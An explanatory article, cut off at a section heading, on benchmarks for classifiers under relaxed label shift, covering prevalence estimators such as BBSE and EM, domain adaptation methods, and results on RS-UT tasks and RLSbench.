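# Benchmarks of relaxed label shift: testing classifiers when class proportions and class appearance change together

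## Label shift, its relaxation, and how class proportions are estimated

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a product review to "favourable" or "unfavourable". It learns from examples whose classes are already known, and it works better on new examples the more they resemble the old ones. In practice they often differ in two ways at once. Some classes become more common and others rarer, and the members of each class also look different, perhaps because a hospital has bought another scanner. Benchmarks of relaxed label shift are collections of datasets on which researchers measure how classifiers, and the methods meant to correct them, perform when both changes happen together. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) built the first standardised benchmark of this kind, *RLSbench*.

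A hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its own X-rays, labelled with diagnoses, form the source. A second hospital wants to use the classifier, and its X-rays, which have no diagnoses, form the target. Here x is an image and y is its class. The class prior p(y), which doctors call the prevalence, is the share of each class in a population. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) describes what the X-rays in each class look like and how often each variety occurs within that class. The subscripts s and t mark source and target.

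Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same classifier flags 5% of patients. The model has not changed, so the patients must have, and the clinic would like to know the real rate of pneumonia and whether it can still rely on the individual predictions. Both questions have answers under label shift, the assumption that p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not:

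p_s(x|y) = p_t(x|y) for every class y.

The outbreak brings in more pneumonia patients, but their X-rays look the way pneumonia X-rays looked in August. The label shift assumption suits problems in which the class causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Covariate shift, the better-known alternative, instead assumes that p(y|x), the probability of the class given the input, stays fixed. That assumption would be wrong in an epidemic, when a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was before. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, and González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) list several other names in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. Some assumption about the shift is necessary because, as Tasche (2026) points out in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, unlabelled target data alone do not determine the target labels if the shift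 may take any form.

### Relaxing the assumption

Disease prevalence is the textbook case of label shift, but even there the assumption tends to fail. Garg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19. As the share of positive patients rose and fell, treatment protocols, the age of the infected population and the virus itself also changed, so positive patients late in the epidemic differed systematically from those in its first months.

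Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The labels put pneumonia at 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Some of this gap may come from the labelling, because the three sites used different procedures to obtain labels from radiology reports. The team also trained a neural network to identify the institution from the image alone, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. If the images of each class had looked the same at both sites, the two collections would have differed only in their class proportions, by 33 percentage points, and no classifier could have averaged better than 66.5% across the two sites.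 The distribution of images within each class, p(x|y), must therefore have differed as well. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than those at NIH, and about four-fifths of its images with a recorded type came from portable machines.

Relaxed label shift keeps the free change in p(y) and allows p(x|y) a limited change. The condition in RLSbench reads

max over y of D(p_s(x|y), p_t(x|y)) ≤ ε,

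where D is some distance between probability distributions and ε is a small positive number. The class whose appearance has changed most sets the value on the left, and p_t(y) may be anything.

What counts as small depends on D. One choice in RLSbench is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the farthest any point has to move when one distribution is rearranged into the other. Another is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. On the raw X-rays of NIH and Mount Sinai, total variation would be close to its maximum of 1, since a network can separate the two sites almost perfectly. But much of what identifies the site, such as the lettering that marks left and right on the film, is unrelated to the lungs, so Garg and colleagues also allow D to compare features computed from the images, provided the features keep everything relevant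 to the class.

They acknowledge that such distances can hardly be verified for a small enough ε with finite samples, and that they have no rigorous account of the sense in which the shifts in popular benchmarks satisfy the condition. Instead, they illustrate the kind of shift they mean with the step from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to ImageNetV2, a later collection that other researchers gathered to replicate it. Whether a given pair of hospitals falls under relaxed label shift therefore remains a matter of judgement. Researchers can use the definition to decide what kind of data to collect, but it gives practitioners no test to run before trusting a correction.

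### Estimating the target proportions

The second hospital wants to know its own prevalence of pneumonia but cannot count the cases directly. The simplest estimate is the unadjusted share of target X-rays that the classifier flags, called classify and count (CC). A variant, probabilistic classify and count (PCC), averages the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. Both names are used in quantification, the field that studies how to estimate class proportions.

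Both go wrong even when label shift holds exactly. Suppose half the patients in the source data have pneumonia, as in a case-control study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Suppose also that, on held-out source data, the classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia (the true positive rate, or TPR) and 20% of those without it (the false positive rate, or FPR). If the prevalence at the second hospital is 10%, the classifier flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of its patients. Most of those flags are false positives, and the unadjusted count is more than twice the true number of cases.

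The confusion-matrix estimator undoes this arithmetic. Let q be the unknown target prevalence and r the share of target patients that the classifier flags. Every flagged patient either has pneumonia or does not, so

r = q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR.

The hospital observes r. It cannot measure TPR and FPR on its own patients, but under label shift it can borrow them from the source: the classifier's decision depends only on the image, so if the images of each class are distributed as before, the rate at which the classifier flags each class is also as before. Solving for q gives

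q̂ = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With r = 0.26 the estimate is 0.06/0.6 = 0.10, which is correct. In quantification this two-class version is called adjusted classify and count (ACC). Epidemiologists had used the idea in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.

With more than two classes the single equation becomes a linear system. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples of class j that the classifier puts into class i. Let q now be the list of target proportions and r the list of predicted ones. Then r = C·q, and the estimate is

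q̂ = C⁻¹·r.

Lipton and colleagues' version, black box shift estimation (BBSE), solves an equivalent system for the ratios w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y). Besides label shift, it requires that every class in the target also occur in the source and that C be invertible. For two classes, C is invertible exactly when TPR and FPR differ. The estimate then converges to the true ratios as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or overconfident.

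Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in r or in the rates, and a weaker classifier makes the divisor smaller. Accordingly, Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of w grows with the inverse square of a number that measures how close C is to being uninvertible. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also warns about small errors in the matrix. The inversion can return negative proportions, so BBSE sets negative weights to zero. A variant, regularised learning under label shift (RLLS), replaces the inversion with an optimisation that looks for positive weights that nearly solve the system and adds a penalty for straying from w = 1, which represents no shift.

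In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard iterative algorithm for maximum likelihood, to find the class proportions that make the observed target inputs most probable. The EM estimator needs the classifier's probabilities, written f_y(x) for class y and input x, and runs as follows.

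1. Start with the source proportions: q(y) = p_s(y).
2. For each target input, multiply each f_y(x) by q(y)/p_s(y), then divide by the sum over classes so that the results add up to 1.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all target inputs. The averages are the new q(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q(y) stops changing.

In the first round the ratio q(y)/p_s(y) equals 1, so step 3 returns the average of the classifier's own probabilities. The probabilistic unadjusted count is thus the EM estimate after one round, and later rounds correct it for the change in class proportions. For example, suppose a classifier gives a pneumonia probability of 0.8 to every X-ray it flags and 0.2 to every other one. These probabilities are correct for the source, where half the patients have pneumonia. If the classifier flags 60% of target patients, the first round gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56,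 the second gives 0.598, and the estimates converge to 0.667. The confusion-matrix formula gives the same value, (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6.

Saerens and colleagues tested both estimators on artificial data with two equally common classes in training. When the true share of one class in the test data was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. They cautioned that EM might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so EM reaches the global maximum.

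A more serious limitation is that EM assumes the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the source patients given a 70% chance of pneumonia have it. Modern neural networks are often badly calibrated. Alexandari and colleagues therefore rescale the network's outputs on held-out source data before running EM, with one parameter for overall confidence and one for each class to remove systematic bias. They also take the source proportions in step 1 from the average calibrated prediction, because using the label counts can make EM estimate a shift where none has happened. With these changes, EM beat BBSE and RLLS across their datasets. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises overconfident predictions during training.

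*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proved that EM converges to the true proportions if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. It also showed that the confusion-matrix estimator is roughly EM with a very coarse calibration, which keeps only the class the classifier chose and not its confidence. This loss of detail explains why EM usually needs less data for the same accuracy. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which proposes a competing method, still describes these two approaches as the dominant ones.

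All of the guarantees assume that p(x|y) does not change, a condition that González and colleagues call "difficult to fulfil or verify" in practice. By design, RLSbench applies RLLS, EM and the average of predicted probabilities to data that violate this assumption.

### From proportions to predictions

An estimate of the proportions can also repair the individual predictions, without any retraining. Bayes' rule gives the reweighting formula:

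new probability of class y = [q̂(y)/p_s(y)]·f_y(x) / Σ_j [q̂(j)/p_s(j)]·f_j(x).

This reweighting is the same operation as step 2 of EM, with the final estimate in place of the provisional one. If the source classes are equally common, the division by p_s(y) cancels and one can multiply by q̂(y) directly. For example, a classifier might give a patient a 45% chance of pneumonia. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10% and p(x|y) stays the same, the weights are 0.2 for pneumonia and 1.8 for its absence, and the patient's probability drops to about 8%.

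Reweighting improves accuracy modestly under pure label shift. In the experiment of Saerens and colleagues with a true share of 10%, the unadjusted network classified 90.1% of cases correctly. Reweighting raised this to 93.6% with the EM estimate and to 94.0% with the true proportions. When the proportions had not changed, reweighting made almost no difference (86.9% against 87.0%). A practitioner who could be sure of label shift would therefore risk little accuracy by always reweighting.

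### What a change in appearance does to the estimate

Now let the second hospital's scanner differ, so that the classifier's true rates there are TPR + δt and FPR + δf. Nobody at the hospital knows this, and the formula still uses the source rates. The share of flagged patients becomes

r = q·(TPR + δt) + (1 − q)·(FPR + δf),

and putting this into the confusion-matrix formula leaves an error of

q̂ − q = [q·δt + (1 − q)·δf] / (TPR − FPR).

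More target X-rays do not reduce this error, because it does not come from sampling. The change in each rate is weighted by the proportion of the class it affects, so at low prevalence a change in the false positive rate matters most. The correction divides by a number that is below 1 for any imperfect classifier, so it enlarges any error the scanner has added to the count.

The unadjusted count has an error of its own, and comparing the two shows when a correction pays:

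r − q = [(1 − q)·FPR − q·(1 − TPR)] + [q·δt + (1 − q)·δf].

The first bracket is the excess of false alarms over missed cases expected from the source rates at the new prevalence. The correction removes this bracket and magnifies the second by dividing it by TPR − FPR. It helps when the class proportions have changed a lot and the appearance of the classes only a little. When the proportions have barely changed, the first bracket is small, so the correction does little except magnify the second.

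For example, two hospitals use the classifier from above, which has a source TPR of 0.8, a source FPR of 0.2 and a source prevalence of 0.5. At the first hospital, prevalence is still 0.5, but a different scanner doubles the FPR to 0.4. At the second, prevalence is only 0.1, and its scanner raises the FPR to 0.25. The TPR is still 0.8 at both. The last three rows of the table use the version of the classifier that gives 0.8 to flagged patients and 0.2 to the rest.

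| | Same prevalence, much noisier scanner | Low prevalence, slightly noisier scanner |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Unadjusted count | 0.60 | 0.305 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.667 | 0.175 |
| Average predicted probability | 0.56 | 0.383 |
| True chance of pneumonia if flagged | 0.667 | 0.262 |
| The same chance after reweighting | 0.889 | 0.459 |

At the hospital with the much noisier scanner, the correction makes the estimate worse. In the source data, where prevalence was 0.5, the classifier raised 10 false alarms and missed 10 cases per 100 patients. These errors cancelled, so the unadjusted count was unbiased. The noisier scanner adds 10 false alarms per 100 patients, which puts the unadjusted count off by 10 percentage points. The correction increases this error to almost 17 points by estimating a prevalence of 0.667, and EM settles on the same value. Reweighting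 the classifier's scores with this estimate then affects predictions for individual patients, because every score above one third becomes a positive prediction. For example, a finer-grained classifier might give a patient a score of 0.45, just short of a diagnosis. Reweighting raises the score to 0.62, and the patient is counted as a pneumonia case. The extra false alarms lower the chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia from 80% to 67%, so the hospital should trust a flag less, but reweighting raises the estimated chance to 89%.

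The same correction also helps the low-prevalence hospital. Its unadjusted count is three times the true prevalence, mostly because false positives among the many healthy patients outnumber the few real cases. The correction reduces the overestimate from 0.205 to 0.075. When the classifier flags a patient there, it assigns an 80% probability of disease, but the true probability is 26%. Reweighting lowers the classifier's figure to 46%. The corrected estimate would remain more accurate than the unadjusted count until the false positive rate reached about 0.47.

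Nobody can tell which situation holds from the share of flagged patients alone. The classifier would also flag a share of 0.60 if its TPR and FPR were unchanged and the prevalence were 0.667. An accurate prevalence estimate doesn't prove that the classes look the same as before, either. If the prevalence is 0.5 and a scanner lowers the TPR by 0.1 and raises the FPR by 0.1, the classifier gets worse but the estimate is still exactly right.

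Even better image quality can make the corrected predictions worse. If prevalence is 0.1 and a better scanner cuts the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.05, the classifier flags 12.5% of patients, which is close to the true 10%. But the correction still subtracts false positives at the old rate, so it estimates prevalence at −12.5%. The software replaces this estimate with zero, and reweighting then gives every patient a zero probability of pneumonia.

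### Methods that adapt the classifier

Reweighting changes the weight of each class but not how the classifier represents images. In these benchmarks, domain adaptation means using unlabelled target data to fit the source-trained model to the new images, which addresses the change in p(x|y). Researchers compare the adapted model with a source-only classifier, which is trained on source data without adaptation. If the adapted model performs worse than this baseline, they call the result negative transfer. Garg and colleagues sort domain adaptation methods into three families.

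Feature alignment trains the network so that its internal features have similar distributions in source and target. In the best-known variant, a second network learns to identify the hospital from these features, while the main network learns features that make the hospital hard to identify.

Self-training uses the model's predictions on target images as pseudo-labels and trains the model on them as if they were real diagnoses. These methods often also require the model to make the same prediction on differently altered copies of one image.

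Test-time adaptation starts with a model already trained on the source data and uses the target data to adjust a small part of it, such as the averages and variances for standardising the network's internal signals.

A change in class proportions can mislead these methods too. If half of the source patients and a tenth of the target patients have pneumonia, matching the overall feature distributions must give some healthy target patients the features of sick ones. The estimators handle changes in proportions well but depend on stable appearance, so it makes sense to combine the two approaches. Any adapted classifier that outputs probabilities can supply the inputs for RLLS, EM or the unadjusted count. If adaptation has brought the classifier's error rates on target images closer to those on source images, δt and δf shrink and the estimate improves.

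## The first image benchmark: 22 tasks with different class proportions in each domain

Four years before RLSbench, Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019), in *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, tested whether domain adaptation still helps when class proportions change. Most adaptation methods of the time assumed that the proportions stayed the same. The team assembled 22 tasks from six image datasets and ran ten published methods and one of their own on them. In each task the source and the target are different domains, meaning collections that differ in style or origin, such as photographs and clip art.

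The tasks form three suites. Digits has four tasks, built from handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and computer-generated digits. Office-Home has six tasks, with 65 classes of everyday objects in ordinary photographs, product photographs and clip art. DomainNet has twelve tasks, with 40 classes in photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches.

Tan and colleagues let both the class proportions, p(y), and the appearance of each class, p(x|y), change, but assume that p(y|x) stays the same. That assumption is more plausible here than in an epidemic, since a recognisable chair keeps its label in any style. They don't limit how much a class's appearance may change, so the shift from photographs to clip art may be larger than the term "relaxed label shift" suggests.

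### Reversing the proportions

The images already differed in style between domains, so the team only had to change the class proportions. For Digits and Office-Home they used a protocol they call RS-UT, for "reversely-unbalanced source" and "unbalanced target". They drew class sizes from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few large classes and many small ones. They gave the first class the largest share of the target, the second class the next largest, and so on, then reversed the order for the source. Zero is therefore the most common digit in every target and the rarest in every source. Office-Home classes are ordered alphabetically. The team did not need to change DomainNet because its domains already have different class proportions, though the differences are smaller.

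For a given list of class sizes, reversing their order between source and target produces the largest possible mismatch. *Imbalance-Agnostic Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Avatar Prototype Alignment* (2023) argues against this design because source and target proportions need not be opposites in practice. RLSbench draws its target proportions at random. *Rethinking the Backbone in Class Imbalanced Federated Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) does too, and it uses the same three Office-Home domains.

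In RS-UT, the most common classes in the target also have the fewest labelled examples in the source, so accuracy may fall because the class proportions differ or simply because those classes have too few training examples. Office-Home is small to begin with, and its clip-art domain has only 1,017 images in this benchmark, about 16 per class on average.

### Why matching overall features goes wrong

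When class proportions differ, feature alignment must give some target examples, sometimes many, the features of the wrong class. Suppose zeros make up 30% of the target and 2% of the source, and each source digit occupies its own region of the feature space. If alignment makes the overall feature distributions of source and target identical, only 2% of the target can lie in the region of the source zeros. At least 28 of every 30 target zeros must therefore have the features of another digit.

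Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, derived a lower bound on the resulting error, which motivated the benchmark. For two classes, and a classifier that works on learned features z,

err_s + err_t ≥ ½·[d(p_s(y), p_t(y)) − d(p_s(z), p_t(z))]²,

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here err_s and err_t are the shares of source and target examples that the classifier gets wrong, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The first distance compares the class proportions and is fixed by the data. Alignment shrinks the second, which raises the bound. Tan and colleagues write the second distance in terms of the images x, but the theorem concerns the features, which are what training can change.

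In a hypothetical two-class version of RS-UT where positives make up 10% of the source and 90% of the target, the distance between the class proportions is 0.73. If alignment is perfect, the feature distance is zero, and the source and target error rates add up to at least ½ × 0.73², or about 0.27. A classifier with 2% error in the source must therefore get at least about a quarter of the target wrong. If alignment is looser, with a feature distance of 0.4 for example, the lower bound on the combined error drops to 0.05.

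Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not necessarily the tightest, and a simple count gives a much larger lower bound on the combined error when alignment is perfect. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier flags the same share r of each. It must be wrong on at least |r − 0.1| of the source and |0.9 − r| of the target, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any r. This argument extends to any number of classes, while the published theorem covers only two.

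Even if class proportions were equal, aligning the overall distributions of the two domains would not be safe, because it can match positives in one domain with negatives in the other. In a counterexample from the same paper, source points lie between −1 and 0 and the upper half are positive, while target points lie between 1 and 2 and the lower half are positive. Labeling every point between −½ and 1½ as positive classifies both domains perfectly. Shifting both sets of points onto the interval from 0 to 1 aligns them exactly, but any classifier that then labels a point correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other.

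*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls alignment methods "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ, but the benchmark's own results show that this is too strong for methods that only partly align the features.

### How the ten methods did

Five of the ten methods align features. The oldest of these is DANN, the variant with two competing networks. Another, MCD, trains two classifiers and adjusts the features until the classifiers' predictions match on target images. Three more methods were designed for domains that share only some of their classes, and one is a version of DANN with a looser alignment target. The tenth is BBSE, the confusion-matrix estimator, which corrects only for label shift.

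The scores below are per-class mean accuracies, which are the percentages of correct predictions within each class, averaged over classes. Each score is also averaged over the tasks in its suite. COAL is the team's own method.

| | Digits | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 74.81 | 51.55 | 62.52 |
| BBSE | 72.14 | 44.33 | 55.25 |
| MCD | 73.10 | 44.93 | 65.42 |
| DANN | 75.98 | 56.85 | 74.46 |
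| COAL | 84.33 | 58.87 | 75.89 |
| Published methods below source-only | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that 8 of the 10 methods frequently cause negative transfer. This matches the Digits results, where eight methods average below the baseline. For Office-Home they count seven such methods, but the averages they print for three methods disagree with the scores for the individual tasks. When the averages are recomputed from those scores, only four methods fall below the baseline. On DomainNet, where the class proportions differ less, only BBSE does.

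The count also depends on how good the baseline is. *SENTRY* (Prabhu, Khare and colleagues, 2020) lists a source-only classifier that reaches 54.39% on Office-Home and 66.80% on DomainNet, several points above the baseline in the original table. Against this classifier, three of the ten methods fail on DomainNet.

DANN beat the source-only classifier and was the best of the ten in all three suites, despite the lower bound. Two design choices in the benchmark helped. The methods were tuned on one DomainNet task, where DANN and three similar methods did best with the alignment term 5 to 10 times weaker than its default. Every method also trained on source batches with roughly equal numbers of examples from each class. In the two-class example, this changes the source from 10% positives to 50%, which halves the gap to the target.

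On the task from USPS to MNIST, DANN scored 42.77% and MCD 20.15% without balanced batches, far below the source-only classifier's 71.35%. With balanced batches, both methods reached about 77%. Balancing raised accuracy in 19 of 25 comparisons, although it hurt MCD on three of five tasks. It is an easy precaution for anyone who trains the source model, because it needs only source labels, but it isn't available to a practitioner who receives a finished model.

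The team also varied the severity of the shift on the same task, moving in steps from balanced classes in both domains to full RS-UT while keeping the total number of images constant. MCD fell from 91.45% to 77.18%, and COAL from 93.42% to 88.12%. At full shift, MCD still scored slightly above the source-only 75.31%, so on this task it had lost most of its advantage but had not caused negative transfer. The source became more unbalanced along with the target, so the drop cannot be attributed to the mismatch between them alone.

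Prabhu and colleagues ran a more controlled test, keeping the SVHN source and the MNIST test set fixed and changing only the class proportions in the unlabelled target images used for adaptation. The source-only score therefore stayed at 68.1%. As the ratio of the largest class to the smallest rose from 1 to 100, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 60.6% for DANN, from 90.7% to 65.9% for InstaPBM, a self-training method, and from 78.8% to 70.0% for COAL. Unbalanced target data can thus eliminate the benefit of adaptation even when the labelled data are unchanged.

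### BBSE and the choice of metric

BBSE scored below the source-only classifier on all 22 tasks. Some of the gaps on Digits are tiny (85.69% against 85.74% on one task), but on Office-Home BBSE lost 7 points on average while DANN gained 5. One reason is that BBSE inverts the confusion matrix, which magnifies any change in the classifier's error rates, as in the scanner example. Another is that with 65 classes the matrix has 4,225 entries, and an Office-Home source has too few images to estimate most of them well.

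Another reason is that the metric penalises even a perfect correction for the target class proportions. Tan and colleagues chose per-class accuracy because a few common classes would dominate ordinary accuracy. If 90% of target images are cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" is 90% accurate. But per-class accuracy weights every class equally, as if all were equally common, so the classifier that scores best ignores the target proportions.

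Reweighting a classifier for new class proportions can raise ordinary accuracy, as intended, yet lower the mean of the per-class accuracies. For example, if the scores of two classes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, a classifier trained on equal numbers of each gets 84% of both right. If one class then shrinks to 10% of the target, with p(x|y) unchanged, reweighting with the true proportions raises ordinary accuracy from 84% to 93%. Accuracy rises to 98% on the common class but drops to 46% on the rare one, so the per-class mean falls from 84% to 72%.

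The benchmark reports accuracies but not the errors in the estimated class proportions, so readers cannot tell how much of BBSE's deficit comes from bad estimates and how much from the scoring. The result is good evidence that correcting for label shift alone does not solve these tasks, but weak evidence about whether the estimates were useful.

Per-class accuracy also ignores how many of the images assigned to a class belong there. *SF(DA)²* (2024) applies the RS-UT idea to VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real, and adapts without access to the source data. Its method raised the harmonic mean of the class accuracies from 16.7% to 70.1%. But its F1 score for cars, which combines the share of cars found with the share of "car" predictions that are right, was 13.3%. If the harmonic mean and the F1 score describe the same runs, at most about one in nine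 images that the model labelled "car" showed a car.

### COAL: aligning each class separately

The team's own method, COAL, combines two existing ideas, aligning features class by class and using self-training to adjust the classifier to the target's class proportions. The classifier holds one vector per class, called a prototype, and scores an image for each class by how closely the direction of the image's features matches that of the prototype.

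1. Train the network on labelled source images, in class-balanced batches.
2. Give every target image a pseudo-label. Within each predicted class, keep the most confident 5%.
3. Train on the source images and the retained target images together.
4. In the same training steps, adjust the prototypes to make predictions on target images less certain, which draws the prototypes towards those images. Adjust the feature extractor in the opposite direction, so that target images gather around the nearest prototype.
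5. Assign new pseudo-labels after each pass through the data, keep 5 percentage points more of them, up to 30%, and repeat.

Selecting images within each class stops the easy classes from crowding out the others. Because COAL keeps the same fraction of every predicted class, the retained images have the class proportions that the classifier predicts. COAL therefore estimates the target proportions from an unadjusted count of the predictions. Any bias in that count enters the training data, and COAL relies on better features to reduce it over time.

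COAL beat the best of the ten methods by 8.4 points on Digits, 2.0 on Office-Home and 1.4 on DomainNet. The comparison on Digits was not quite even, because COAL had separate settings for that suite, including special ones for SVHN, while the other methods kept the settings chosen on DomainNet.

In an ablation over eight tasks, the full method averaged 77.44%. The average fell to 72.23% without self-training on pseudo-labels and to 74.98% without prototype alignment, so self-training contributed more. On the DomainNet task from photographs to sketches, COAL scored 70.50% with balanced source batches and 59.23% without them, while DANN scored 68.92% without them.

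### Later scores on the same tasks

At the time of these results, the standard starting point was ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Later methods using the same network soon beat COAL's 58.87% on the six Office-Home tasks. SENTRY, by Prabhu and colleagues, reached 65.25% on those tasks and 81.39% on DomainNet.

SENTRY addresses the main danger of self-training, that a model becomes more confident in its own mistakes. It makes three randomly altered copies of each target image. If the model's prediction stays the same for most of the copies, training raises its confidence on that image. Otherwise, training lowers it. On the task from photographs to clip art, accuracy was 44.9% when training raised confidence on all target images, 55.3% when it did so only for consistent images, and 56.8% when it also lowered confidence on the rest. Using the true labels to decide which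 predictions to reinforce raised accuracy to 80.1%. Most of the remaining errors on that task therefore come from failing to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones during training.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, report 67.15% on Office-Home and 82.27% on DomainNet. They brought estimated proportions back, in a much gentler form than BBSE. After three passes of training they count the confident pseudo-labels in each class and compute the ratio M of estimated target share to source share. They then multiply the model's probability for that class by

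1 / (1.5 + exp(−√M))

before assigning new pseudo-labels. For one class that is nine times as common in the target and another that is nine times rarer, full reweighting would shift the odds between them by a factor of 81. This formula shifts them by about 1.4, enough to change only borderline cases. On the task from clip art to product photographs it raised accuracy from 66.57% to 68.99%. The weights influence the labels used in training and leave the final predictions alone, which may be why they helped even under per-class scoring. The lead over SENTRY is less certain, as the team fixed a single random seed and SENTRY remained ahead on two of the six tasks.

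The two teams got opposite results from balancing the target by pseudo-label, the other half of what RLSbench calls resampling. Prabhu and colleagues gained 0.5 to 0.9 points from it, and 2.9 to 3.7 when they removed another part of SENTRY that also encourages varied predictions. Sun and colleagues lost about 1 point on Office-Home and left it out. *Class Overwhelms* (2023) also advises against it, because early pseudo-labels are often wrong and balancing by them can introduce new bias. How much balancing helps probably depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are and on what else the method does to keep predictions varied.

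Other researchers have applied the protocol to new problems. *Imbalanced Open Set Domain Adaptation via Moving-threshold Estimation and Gradual Alignment* (Ru, Tian and colleagues, 2023) adds target classes that the source lacks. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) uses RS-UT data to test adaptation after deployment.

In *Regularized Transport Weights* (November 2026), Guo, Sinha and colleagues measured how much a few target labels help on the same six Office-Home tasks. They trained only a simple classifier on frozen ResNet-50 features and measured ordinary accuracy, so their scores are not comparable with those above. Reweighting source images to resemble the target gave an average of 50.6% with no target labels. Labelling 100 target images selected by their method raised the average to 64.6%. An older selection method did about as well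 (64.5%), and 100 randomly chosen images gave 59.2%. In this set-up, labelling fewer than two images per class raised accuracy far more than refining the weights did.

*Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) lists results on the ordinary version of Office-Home for CLIP, a newer model pretrained on images paired with captions and given no training on the source. CLIP correctly classified 67.8% of clip art, 89.0% of product images and 89.8% of everyday photographs. These scores are much higher than those of ResNet-50 on RS-UT, although the class proportions and the metric differ. Because CLIP was not trained on the source, it also cannot inherit the source's class imbalance. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) argues that such broad training may already cover most changes in appearance, which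 would leave class proportions as the main problem. If so, these tasks would be closer to pure label shift, which the estimators were designed for.

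## RLSbench: how it is built and how adaptation methods did without correction

The first benchmark contains only images, and most comparisons on it use one extreme reversal of the class proportions. Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to cover images, text and tabular data, and to vary how much the class proportions change. They also wanted comparable results. Several teams had modified adaptation methods to handle changing proportions, but their datasets, baselines and evaluation rules differed so much that nobody could tell which methods worked best.

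RLSbench has 14 datasets (11 image, two tabular and one text). Each has one source and several targets, which gives 56 source–target pairs in total. Combining these with five levels of severity and two random seeds gives 560 pairs, on which the team trained over 30,000 models. Garg and colleagues presented an earlier version in 2022 with only the 11 image datasets and just over 200 pairs.

### The datasets

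| What changes the appearance | Datasets | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Camelyon | Whether a tissue image contains a tumour |
| Region and year | FMoW | How people use the land or building in a satellite image |
| Style | DomainNet, Office-Home | Kind of object |
| Synthetic to real | VisDA | Kind of object |
| Subpopulation | Entity13, Entity30, Living17, Nonliving26 | Broad category of object or animal |
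| Image corruption | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Kind of object |
| Time | MIMIC Readmission | Whether a patient will return to hospital |
| Time | Retiring Adults | Whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, from US census data |

The four subpopulation datasets come from BREEDS, a collection that regroups ImageNet photographs into broad classes. The source data might contain some breeds of dog and the target data others, but all are labeled "dog". The corruptions in the CIFAR datasets are artificial effects such as blur and noise. The task in CivilComments, the text dataset, is to classify online comments as toxic or not.

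Every dataset also has a target from the same domain as its source. In these pairs p(x|y) stays the same, so changing the class proportions produces pure label shift. The pairs serve as a control, because if an adaptation method fails on them, the change in proportions alone is enough to explain the failure. Each dataset has one such pair, and together they make up a quarter of the suite, so an average over all pairs mixes pure and relaxed label shift.

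The 560 pairs are also less varied than a reader might expect from so many, and a result that holds for most of RLSbench mainly concerns photographs of objects. The evaluation scripts that Garg and colleagues released list 43 targets for the eleven image datasets, which leaves 13 for text and tables. BREEDS supplies 16 of the 43 and CIFAR another 10. Camelyon, the only image dataset in which the hospital changes, supplies three, one of which is the control.

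The models are small by current standards. The census classifier in the released code takes ten inputs and has two hidden layers of 100 units each. The text classifier is DistilBERT, a compact language model. The networks for Camelyon and BREEDS start from random weights, while those for the other image datasets start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on ImageNet would have spoiled the BREEDS tasks, because the network would already have been trained on labelled examples of the target subpopulations.

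Garg and colleagues recommend CIFAR-10, Entity13, Living17, VisDA and Retiring Adults for people with less computing power. They say these datasets reproduce the main findings and failures.

### Drawing new class proportions

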